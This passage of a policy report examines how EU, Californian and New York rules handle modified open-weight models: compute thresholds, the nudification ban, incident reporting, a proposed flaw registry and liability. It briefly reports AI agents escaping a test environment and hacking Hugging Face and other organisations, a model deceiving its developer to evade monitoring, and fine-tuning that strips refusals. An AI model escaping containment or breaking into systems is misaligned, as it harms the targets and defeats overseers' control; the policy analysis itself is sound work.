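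A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose A trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If company B fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of medical text, it uses

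6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

which is 50,000 times less than the threshold. B would need five trillion tokens to reach it. Even 100 million is generous for a job like this. The medical consultations in the *SafeTune* experiment probably came to a few million tokens.

Developers don't always publish how much compute they used, so the guidelines include two fallback thresholds.

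| What B knows about the original | Threshold | How far B's fine-tuning falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 50,000 times |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 79,000 times |
| Compute unknown, any other general-purpose model | A third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² | About 800 times |

The last threshold is 63 times lower than the one based on A's real figure, so a fine-tuner has good reason to find out that figure. B may use a fallback only if it can neither learn A's figure nor estimate it. If A's model card gives the numbers of parameters and tokens, B can do the calculation above.

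When somebody merges the weights of several models, the Commission counts the compute that went into all of them toward the merged model's total. Merging two unrelated models like A's would give a total of 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, even if the merge took a few minutes on a home computer. Most merges combine fine-tunes of the same parent model, and the rule doesn't specify whether to count the shared training twice.

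### Why is the bar so high?

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the main reason for the high threshold is to let the great majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. With so many derivatives in circulation, a low threshold could create more providers than any regulator could supervise. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same dataset takes more compute, so a fixed limit would treat people who modify large models more harshly for the same work.

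A better argument in the guidelines is that a modification that passes the threshold can change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen, so the modifier should be responsible for it. This implies that the original provider can foresee smaller changes and should plan for them. Removing refusals is one of the most foreseeable modifications. On this reading, the developer of a very capable open model has to assess what the model can do without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

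Critics such as Gomes reply that compute measures how much work a fine-tuner did, which is a poor guide to what the work changed. Williams and colleagues proposed a trigger based on changes to the safeguards instead.

The European Commission could argue that someone who strips the refusals from one of the most advanced models has become its provider, because the one-third figure is only "indicative" and the underlying test covers systemic risk as well as capability. But the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third, so someone who relied on that would have a fair complaint. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion today, and says that it may change its approach as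 technology and the market evolve.

### What would a new provider owe?

For most models, a lower threshold would do little for safety, because the fine-tuner would still not have to check whether the model refused dangerous requests. If B became the provider of its medical version, its duties would cover only the modification. It would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. If B released the result as open source, the documentation duty would not apply.

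The threshold matters much more when the original model has systemic risk. A modifier who crosses it takes on the full set of duties for such models and must notify the Commission. In practice, most of the trouble comes from modifications that use little compute but weaken a capable model's safeguards. A fine-tuner who makes one has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models unless the Commission goes beyond its own indicative threshold.

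B could face stricter duties because of its product than because of its training. If B sells the model as part of a medical device that needs outside assessment, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute it used. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, accuracy and human oversight, among others. The Act also requires whoever supplies a model for such a system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, access and help the provider will get. The exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, so A would apparently need an agreement with B and with every similar company, which seems impractical for a developer whose model has been downloaded millions of times.

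The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed these requirements. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the longer wait for important safeguards.

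The Omnibus improved the rules for handing over responsibility. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, it replaces the original company as provider. The original company must now supply documentation, the system's known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many cautious developers will probably do so.

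### The ban on nudification tools

The Omnibus also added two prohibitions that began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual images, video or sound of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither prohibition was in the Commission's original proposal. The Council and the Parliament each put them forward in 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

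A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system meant for this purpose. A provider also breaks it by supplying a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and repeatable "without requiring significant technical modification". A deployer breaks it only by using a system in order to make such material.

The ban on AI systems that undress people has no compute threshold and no open-source exemption. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary on a Swedish digital rights blog, Alexandersson (2026) treats a developer who fine-tunes a lawful image model to undress people, or makes an adapter for that purpose, as a provider. That seems right where the developer offers a working tool. But the ban applies to AI *systems*, and Alexandersson considers it far from obvious that distributing weights alone falls under it. Most of the deepfake adapters on Civitai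 and Hugging Face were distributed only as weights.

The original developer's responsibility depends largely on what "significant" means. Most of the image tools that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face would undress a person without any modification, so whoever supplies them in the EU now needs safeguards. Responsibility is less clear when a model refuses until somebody adds a small adapter. If "significant" refers to effort, fifteen minutes of training hardly qualifies, and the original developer would have to guard against such adapters, which no current method does reliably. If it refers to the effect on the model, responsibility passes to the person who made the adapter.

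The second reading is more workable, though it would let a developer release an image model with weak safeguards and blame whoever removed them. The Omnibus partly addresses this by requiring state-of-the-art safeguards, which could include cleaning the training data, a measure that is harder to reverse than trained refusals. Under the Omnibus, how much a developer must do about reported misuse also depends on how it released the system, including whether the release was open source.

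Whether the ban covers private users is also disputed. Alexandersson writes that it does, but the ban binds "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal purposes, and the Omnibus left that exclusion in place. F could still face prosecution under national criminal law for making such pictures at home.

The ban on systems that generate child abuse material has an exception where national law provides a defence, and the Omnibus mentions red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as a legitimate use. A hub in a country without such a defence still can't run these tests without legal risk.

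### Who enforces the rules?

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand information, test a model, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, though for open weights that would only stop new downloads from pages the provider controls. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

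Which regulator oversees a chatbot depends on whether its developer also made the underlying model. If A builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office generally oversees both. If B builds one on A's model, a national authority generally oversees the chatbot, while the AI Office oversees the model. A fault that began in A's training and got worse in B's training would therefore involve two regulators. B can file a formal complaint with the AI Office if it thinks A has broken the rules.

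National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the nudification ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Individuals can complain to them or go to court. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission also announced requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. App stores are a reasonable place to start because people often find these tools there, but none of the four is a model hub. The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the same day and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Developers and hubs will want the guidelines to settle what counts as a significant modification and whether a file of weights can be a system.

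## Who reports an incident when nobody sees the whole chain?

Regulators can't investigate a dangerous model until somebody notices the harm and reports it. The developer of a closed model can often do both, because it has the logs. With an open-weight model, one person may see the harm, another may be able to explain it, and a third may be able to fix it, and these people may not know of each other.

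An incident report can warn other people who use the same model and help its developer find the cause. Over time, reports also show regulators what is going wrong and how badly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California wrote its law on the most advanced models largely to generate such evidence for later policy. But reports alone don't give a rate of harm, because that also requires knowing how often people use a model, and nobody can count the private uses of a downloaded one.

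A useful report requires someone who recognises the harm, can trace it to a particular model and knows where to send the report. It also requires evidence, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission expects providers to keep records before anything goes wrong, because warning signs are often scattered and easily overwritten. The developer of an open-weight model has no records of private use to keep, and some inference hosts deliberately keep none.

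### Who must report what?

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law. New York's counterpart is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the EU, the AI Act sets the reporting duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds time limits for developers that sign it.

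| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred |
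| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on severity |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The system's provider; a deployer who finds an incident must inform the provider and the authority | Serious incidents | The national authority where the incident happened | Normally 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

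If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the appropriate authority, such as the police. Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

None of these rules makes a hub report harm caused by a model it distributes, or makes an inference host report harm merely because it runs someone else's model. (Hosts' duty to report child-abuse material is separate.)

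### Does misuse of a modified copy count in California or New York?

California and New York recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident, and most of them assume the developer still controls its model.

| Critical safety incident | Does it cover a modified open copy? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals the weights without authorisation, and a person is hurt or killed | Hardly ever, because a permissive licence authorises anyone to copy and change them |
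| A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm | Yes, if the harm is large enough and of the right kind |
| Loss of control of a model causes injury or death | Possibly, although neither law explains whose control matters |
| A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | No, because the developer has neither on a private copy |

The second kind matters most. Both laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for modification and copying, so publishing weights clearly counts as deployment. But a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal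 personally directs an attack and uses a model with its refusals removed as an assistant, the attack doesn't fit that last category, however much damage it causes.

A self-spreading program comes closer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it moves between devices. Nobody would be supervising such a worm, but it would still have to cause damage on a vast scale, using a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model that large would be awkward to run on the ordinary computers a worm infects.

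In the invented chain, A's model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about one sixteenth of the American threshold. Even if A's model had exceeded the threshold, fine-tuner B wouldn't be a "frontier developer", because that term covers only those who used that much computing power themselves. A would have to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but neither law specifies whether B's version counts as one of them. If it doesn't, nobody has to report incidents involving B's version.

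A developer also has to know about an incident before it can report it. New York's reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes bad news harder to ignore than in California, where the period starts on "discovering" the incident. The largest developers must publish their procedures for identifying incidents. But neither law requires anyone to search for misuse of released weights, and A would probably learn of it from the press, if at all.

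Members of the public can report directly to either state, so hosts, hubs and researchers don't have to rely on A to report an incident. But they must explain why the incident qualifies, which may require training figures they don't have. Officials must review developers' reports but need not review those from the public.

Even a successful report does little to warn others. California and New York exempt the reports from public-records requests and plan to publish only anonymised annual totals, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Officials may pass reports to other parts of government, but they don't have to tell the fine-tuners and hosts using the same weights.

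### The Hugging Face break-in

In the first prominent test of California's threshold, the developer had far more information than A would have. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and the state concluded that the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the industry.

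GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, clearer rules on which data developers must preserve, and better ways to attribute an AI agent's actions. Reporting near misses would help a lot with open weights, because the same fault can harm somebody else using another copy of the model. But if only frontier developers have to preserve data, the rule won't cover most open-weight incidents, because the evidence is in a host's logs or on a user's own machine.

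On 18 November, California's government published recommendations for broader incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies and state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Lawmakers could extend reporting to fine-tuners and hosts. A shutdown order could stop a hosted model but not the copy on F's computer, which makes an early warning to F more valuable.

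### Would the EU rules catch more?

The EU's threshold for harm is much lower. A single death or serious damage to one person's health counts as a serious incident, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. So do serious harm to property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not exclude incidents involving a modified copy of a model.

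This duty to report falls on providers of models with systemic risk. A trained its model with fewer than the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so A has no duty to report unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. Light fine-tuning doesn't make B the provider of such a model.

The Code requires signatories above the threshold to monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give downstream developers, users and others a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The American laws don't require this. A developer that did it properly would have a fair chance of hearing about harm from somebody else's version of its model.

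The developer must then describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's part in events and the root cause. It must update the authorities every four weeks until it resolves the incident and send a final report within 60 days after that. If the incident happened on a private machine, the developer may never be able to provide much of this information. An incomplete report is still useful because the authorities may receive another with the missing facts.

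The reporting duty for high-risk systems applies to the product, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on A's model will have to report serious incidents with the tool, whatever happened to the weights beforehand. Its report goes to a national authority, so A may not hear of it. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers this duty but not the separate one for models with systemic risk, so it doesn't settle how to connect a product report in one country with a fault in a model used across the EU.

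### One wrong answer, from F back to A

Suppose B's fine-tuning causes the medical model to describe a dangerous combination of two common heart medicines as safe. In March a customer of inference host E gets this answer, checks it with a pharmacist and complains to E. E blocks the question that afternoon. Nobody has been hurt, E's own customers are safe, and E doesn't tell anyone else about the error.

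In April, F asks the copy at home about an elderly father's prescriptions and gets the same answer. The father ends up in hospital. The doctor records a drug interaction and doesn't ask where the advice came from.

| Party | What it could do next | Where the report may stop |
|---|---|---|
| E | Send B the exchange from its logs, with the customer's details removed | In March, because E has no duty to tell anyone |
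| F | Save the answer and complain on the model's page | At the hospital, if F doesn't connect the advice with the illness or is too ashamed to mention it |
| Hub D | Forward the complaint to C | In an inbox, if D treats it as a dispute between users |
| C | Put the same question to B's version and find that compression isn't to blame | With C, if C has lost interest or never recorded the parent model |
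| B | Put the question to A's model, get the right answer and correct its own training | With B, which has no list of the people and hosts using its version |
| A | Warn other fine-tuners that medical training can introduce this fault | With A, if they don't follow its announcements |

No rule in the earlier table requires any of these steps, assuming nobody has sold the model as a medical device. Even if A's model were large enough for all the rules on models to apply, one hospital admission would fall far below the American threshold for catastrophic harm. The admission would probably count as a serious incident in the EU, but A couldn't report it before learning that its model was involved.

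E could have made the most valuable report in March, but didn't. It would have taken perhaps an hour, and B could then have put a warning on its page before F asked the question, though F would still have had to see it. A legal duty on inference hosts to notify the model's publisher of serious faults, including near misses, would have required E to report the fault without having to decide who was responsible for it.

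### Public incident databases

When official channels don't apply, people can turn to public databases. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone, and editors group them into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI Incidents Monitor that relies heavily on news coverage. The OECD has also drawn up a common reporting framework, and the European Commission wants the AI Act's incident monitoring to match this framework where possible.

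These databases show patterns that no single company would publish, and a developer can search them for its own products. But they depend heavily on journalists, who seldom name the exact version of a model, and an entry that mentions only "a chatbot" is of little use to B. Harm at home, like F's, rarely makes the news, so the entries are better for discovering what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

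### Reporting a flaw before it hurts someone

A flaw report describes a weakness that could cause harm, so people can file one before anyone is hurt. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI lags far behind software security in handling such reports. It proposes a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers; company programmes that accept reports on a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith testers from legal action; and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters most here because some flaws appear in several developers' models.

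Open weights make flaws easier to reproduce. A researcher who finds a flaw in a closed service may be unable to reproduce it a week later because the company has changed the model. With open weights, anyone can put the heart-medicine question to B's exact file, compare the answer with the one A's file gives, and send the result to both A and B, without needing E's private logs or F's medical history.

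The software industry has developed a process for handling reports of security flaws over several decades. Typically, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the program's maintainer. The maintainer confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and an authorised organisation assigns it a number under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which began in 1999. The public entry describes the flaw and usually lists the affected versions. Companies can then automatically compare these entries with a list of the components in their own products.

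A shared vulnerability number helps even when users have never heard of the affected component. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a small piece of free software used inside a huge number of products. The flaw's number, CVE-2021-44228, showed security teams around the world that they were all dealing with the same problem. Finding every copy still took a lot of work because many companies had no complete list of their software components.

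### What would derivatives need?

A similar system for models would need to record which model each version was built from, so that a warning about B's version could reach C's. Hubs don't require those records, and hashes can't replace them because they identify only exact copies.

The hub would also need a working contact for each model. SB 53 sensibly requires frontier developers to publish a way for people to reach them, but the rule doesn't cover hobbyists. If nobody answered a report, the hub could forward it to whoever uploaded the parent model. Inference hosts should tell application builders exactly which version each host is running, so that builders know whether a warning applies to them.

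The third requirement is a shared identifier for each flaw. The numbering system used for software flaws can't be copied directly, because a model might give a dangerous answer in only three of ten attempts, and further training might remove the fault or make it worse. Each entry would need a repeatable test that specifies the settings and the number of attempts. The registry could mark each derivative model as affected, unaffected or untested, with "untested" as the default.

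There are so many derivatives that most would never be tested, which is tolerable if hubs run the test on the most downloaded ones and show the warning on the rest. Inference hosts should receive new entries automatically, because they can protect all their customers at once. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model can cause many applications to fail in related ways, so a single entry could help prevent many failures. The registry would have to work across borders. Tse and colleagues also cite TC260, a Chinese standards committee, which wants open-source developers and communities to cooperate on clearer rules for disclosing risks.

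### Would it be worth the trouble?

Hobbyists like C compress models in their spare time and never agreed to handle complaints, so they shouldn't have to investigate them. C would only need to name the parent model and forward serious reports, which the hub could do if C were away. The registry would cost more, since somebody has to read the reports and repeat the tests. Relying on one funder would be a mistake. The CVE programme, for example, nearly lost its US government contract in April 2025. New York will charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of running its RAISE office, and a similar levy on large developers, hubs and hosts could pay for a registry.

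False reports are harder to handle. A competitor could flood a model's page with invented faults, and moderators of federated networks already find it hard to act on accusations from other instances that they can't confirm. A repeatable test helps because the registry can run it before publishing anything. It doesn't help much with reports of misuse, where the evidence is what a person did with the model. These reports need human judgement and should go to the host or the police rather than on a public list.

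Privacy limits what hosts can share. E's logs contain health information, and a customer who trusted E with it may object to E sharing even an edited version. For most flaws, E can write a new question that produces the same bad answer and send only that. If no new question works, E should ask the customer before sharing anything from the logs, even if that delays or prevents the report.

People may also keep quiet to avoid blame. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason not to report, and recommend making reports easier to file and guarding against conflicts of interest. GovAI proposes piloting legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. The European Commission says a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice. Protecting the act of reporting seems reasonable as long as it doesn't excuse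 the underlying fault, since otherwise a developer could gain immunity just by filing a report.

Publishing flaws can help attackers too. Software maintainers often keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready, and most users eventually install it, but saved copies of a model may never be repaired. That is a reason to publish sooner when the flaw is an innocent mistake about heart medicines, because F can avoid the question even without a new file. If a weakness makes a model more useful to criminals, the registry could send the details to developers and hosts in confidence and publish only the number, the affected versions and the severity.

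## Who is liable when a modified copy causes harm?

If F's family works out that the medical model's mistake about heart medicines put the father in hospital, they may want compensation. B's fine-tuning caused the mistake, but F was running C's compressed copy.

The father could sue for *negligence*, but he would have to show that someone owed him a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused his injury. He could also bring a *product liability* claim, which generally requires him to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Criminal law is less useful to him because it mainly punishes people who meant to do harm or knew they were helping with it. Some intermediaries have *immunity*, which protects them from legal claims over material that other people supply.

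### Is a file of weights a product?

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), from the European Parliament and Council, counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and counts the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It replaces a directive from 1985 and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Weights released before then apparently stay under the old rules, but a substantially modified version released later is a new product.

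The Directive doesn't mention weights. It excludes "information", including the contents of e-books and bare source code, so A could argue that its weights are also information, since they are only a list of numbers that do nothing until somebody loads them into a program. A court would more probably treat them as software or a component of it, since the weights determine what the program does.

B could also argue that its model's answer was just bad medical advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader suffered a painful reaction. The father would reply that he is suing over the program that generated the answer. He seems to have the better argument, because the Directive's preamble names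 AI systems as products and holds manufacturers responsible if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

### Who escapes through the open-source exclusion?

The European Parliament and Council excluded free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to a public repository isn't commercial in itself, so hobbyist C faces little risk of liability. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

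A's position is less clear. A company can supply something for free and still be acting commercially, and one that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service probably is. Weights also may not count as open-source software, because the preamble describes software with openly shared source code, which weights alone don't provide.

When a company builds non-commercial open software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for its defects. An application builder that put C's file into a paid health app would therefore be liable for the file's defects. F ran the file directly, so the father has no such company to sue. Gomes observed that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to be careful but doesn't address non-commercial misuse. In the EU, one reason for this gap is that non-commercial open software is excluded from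 the liability rules.

### Is B the manufacturer?

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as its manufacturer. This rule has no compute threshold, so B could count as a manufacturer even though its fine-tuning was far too small to make it a provider under the AI Act's guidelines.

Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Turning a general model into a medical adviser may well qualify. Removing refusals is harder to classify, because a careful developer will have foreseen it. If A's risk assessment discusses copies with refusals removed,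 the person who removes them could argue that the change wasn't "substantial", which would leave A as the more obvious defendant. The kind of testing OpenAI did on gpt-oss could then perversely increase a developer's exposure to liability.

The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" is harder to interpret. Under the Directive, a manufacturer has control over a modification that it "authorises or consents to", and a permissive licence authorises everybody to modify the model. Read literally, the Directive would put every derivative within A's control, and A could not defend itself by showing that the defect appeared after release. But lawmakers seem to have been thinking of companies that approve particular updates or add-ons, and a court could require consent to the particular change. B would probably remain liable on either reading, because anyone who develops a product or puts their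 own name on it also counts as a manufacturer.

| Party | Likely position in the father's claim | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Not liable if it shows that the fault wasn't in its weights at release | A court decides that A's licence gave it control over B's change |
| Fine-tuner B | Liable as a manufacturer | B released the model as open-source software outside any commercial activity |
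| Hobbyist C | Excluded | C earns money from the files |
| Hub D | Not liable for storing C's file | D sells models in a way that makes them look like its own, and can't name a responsible company in the EU within a month |
| Inference host E | Not involved in F's download | The injured person is E's customer; E could then be liable as importer or distributor, or as manufacturer if it uses its own brand |
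| F | Not a manufacturer, but might be negligent under national law | F had good reason to trust the answer |

### What would the father have to prove?

He has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them. If his claim is plausible, a court can order B to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if B refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The Directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such technology.

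These rules help less when nobody has the evidence. B can't disclose a conversation that took place on F's machine, and if F has deleted it, the father may not be able to show that the model gave the advice. But if F saved it, open weights make it easier to find out which model was at fault, because an expert can test A's, B's and C's versions with the same question. If A's gives the right answer and the other two don't, A has its defence and the father knows whom to sue.

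B can't rely on a disclaimer in its licence, because the Directive forbids contract terms that limit liability to an injured person. A warning on the model's page doesn't make a defective product safe either. F's failure to check with a pharmacist wouldn't reduce the father's claim against B, since a third party's mistake doesn't count against the victim. If F had taken the medicines, a court could reduce F's compensation because of F's carelessness, and it could do the same if F had ignored a corrected version.

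### What does the Directive leave out?

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. A bank couldn't bring such a claim against the maker of a model that helped somebody break into the bank's systems. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake could claim for a medically recognised psychological illness, but not for the loss of privacy alone. She would also have to show that the model was defective, although it did exactly what its maker intended. The EU's ban on nudification tools may help her, because courts presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

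For other losses, claimants depend on national law and usually have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

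The subject came up again in October 2026, after AI agents at large developers had broken into other organisations' systems. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said that members of the European Parliament including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss had pointed to gaps in the law. He thought neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

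New fault rules would help a hacked business sue a developer whose own AI agent escaped. They would be less help to people harmed by downloaded models, because those people often can't find the person at fault.

### What if somebody else removed the safeguards?

American product liability is mostly state law. Suppose a criminal uses a copy of A's model with its refusals removed to attack a clinic's computers, and an injured patient sues A. A would argue that the harm came from whoever removed the refusals and whoever carried out the attack. Courts call a later act that relieves the first party of liability a superseding cause, and an unforeseeable crime usually qualifies. A could hardly claim that this was unforeseeable, though, because Hugging Face has hosted thousands of models with their safeguards removed.

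Courts have dealt with a similar question about modified machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer had no duty to design a machine with safety features that nobody could defeat, even if it could foresee the change. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a teenager lost part of an arm. The same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. Other states give more weight to whether the change was foreseeable.

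If courts apply these cases to models, A might owe its users a warning but not tamper-proof safeguards. A warning may help a careful fine-tuner, but the patient never sees it. The analogy is also too favourable to A, because a factory that cuts a hole in a gate endangers its own workers, whereas a model stripped of its safeguards can spread to thousands of strangers.

The patient would also have to show that A's release made a difference. If the attacker could have used another open model of similar ability, A can argue that the attack would have happened anyway. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models could support such a defence. Because of this defence, each dangerous release makes it harder to hold the next developer responsible.

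Courts would probably find it easier to blame a fine-tuner who removed a model's refusals and advertised it for hacking than one who weakened them by accident. The second fine-tuner could still be negligent, since research has shown for several years that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and a basic test for this is cheap. But suing a hobbyist is seldom worth the cost, because most couldn't pay damages.

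Host E knew about the heart-medicine fault in March. If it had left the fault in place and one of its own customers had then fallen ill, it might well have been negligent. But it probably owed F no duty, because American and English courts rarely require anyone to warn strangers about a danger they didn't create.

The best-known American ruling on a chatbot, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a closed service. A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims to proceed on the basis that the app's design was a product. The judge also let her pursue Google as a component maker, because she alleged that it had taken a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the decision. A developer that publishes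 weights and has no contact with the companies using them would have a better defence than Google had, but one that helps a customer build a product would be more exposed to liability.

### Does Section 230 protect hubs and inference hosts?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It doesn't protect anyone who helped create or develop the information, and it doesn't block federal prosecutions or copyright claims.

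Hub D has a strong case for immunity, because C supplied the file and D only stores it. Its case would be weaker if the claim concerned something D had designed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, because the claim concerned the company's own product, not anyone's messages. By the same logic, Hugging Face's immunity may be weaker for Spaces that run on its machines than for the files it stores.

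E's position is harder to predict. A court could easily find that E helped to create the answer, because it didn't exist until E's computers generated it. E could argue that the customer wrote the question, that B trained the model and that E only ran the calculation. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. No appeal court has decided whether it protects a company that hosts an open-weight model. A and B can't rely on Section 230 for the weights they publish, because those are their own work.

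In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for material its users store, unless the host knows the material is illegal and fails to remove it promptly. This rule suits a hub, where users upload the model weights, but it fits an inference host poorly because the model generates the answers and no user uploads them.

### When is it a crime to make or use a model?

Using an AI model doesn't shield a person from prosecution for fraud, hacking or harassment. Private use at home is harder to prosecute. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of obscene pictures of children. A judge dismissed the charge of possessing them at home, on constitutional grounds, but let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The prosecutors appealed. The federal Take It Down Act makes it a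 crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent, but not to make them. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further, making it an offence to create such a picture of an adult or ask someone else to create one.

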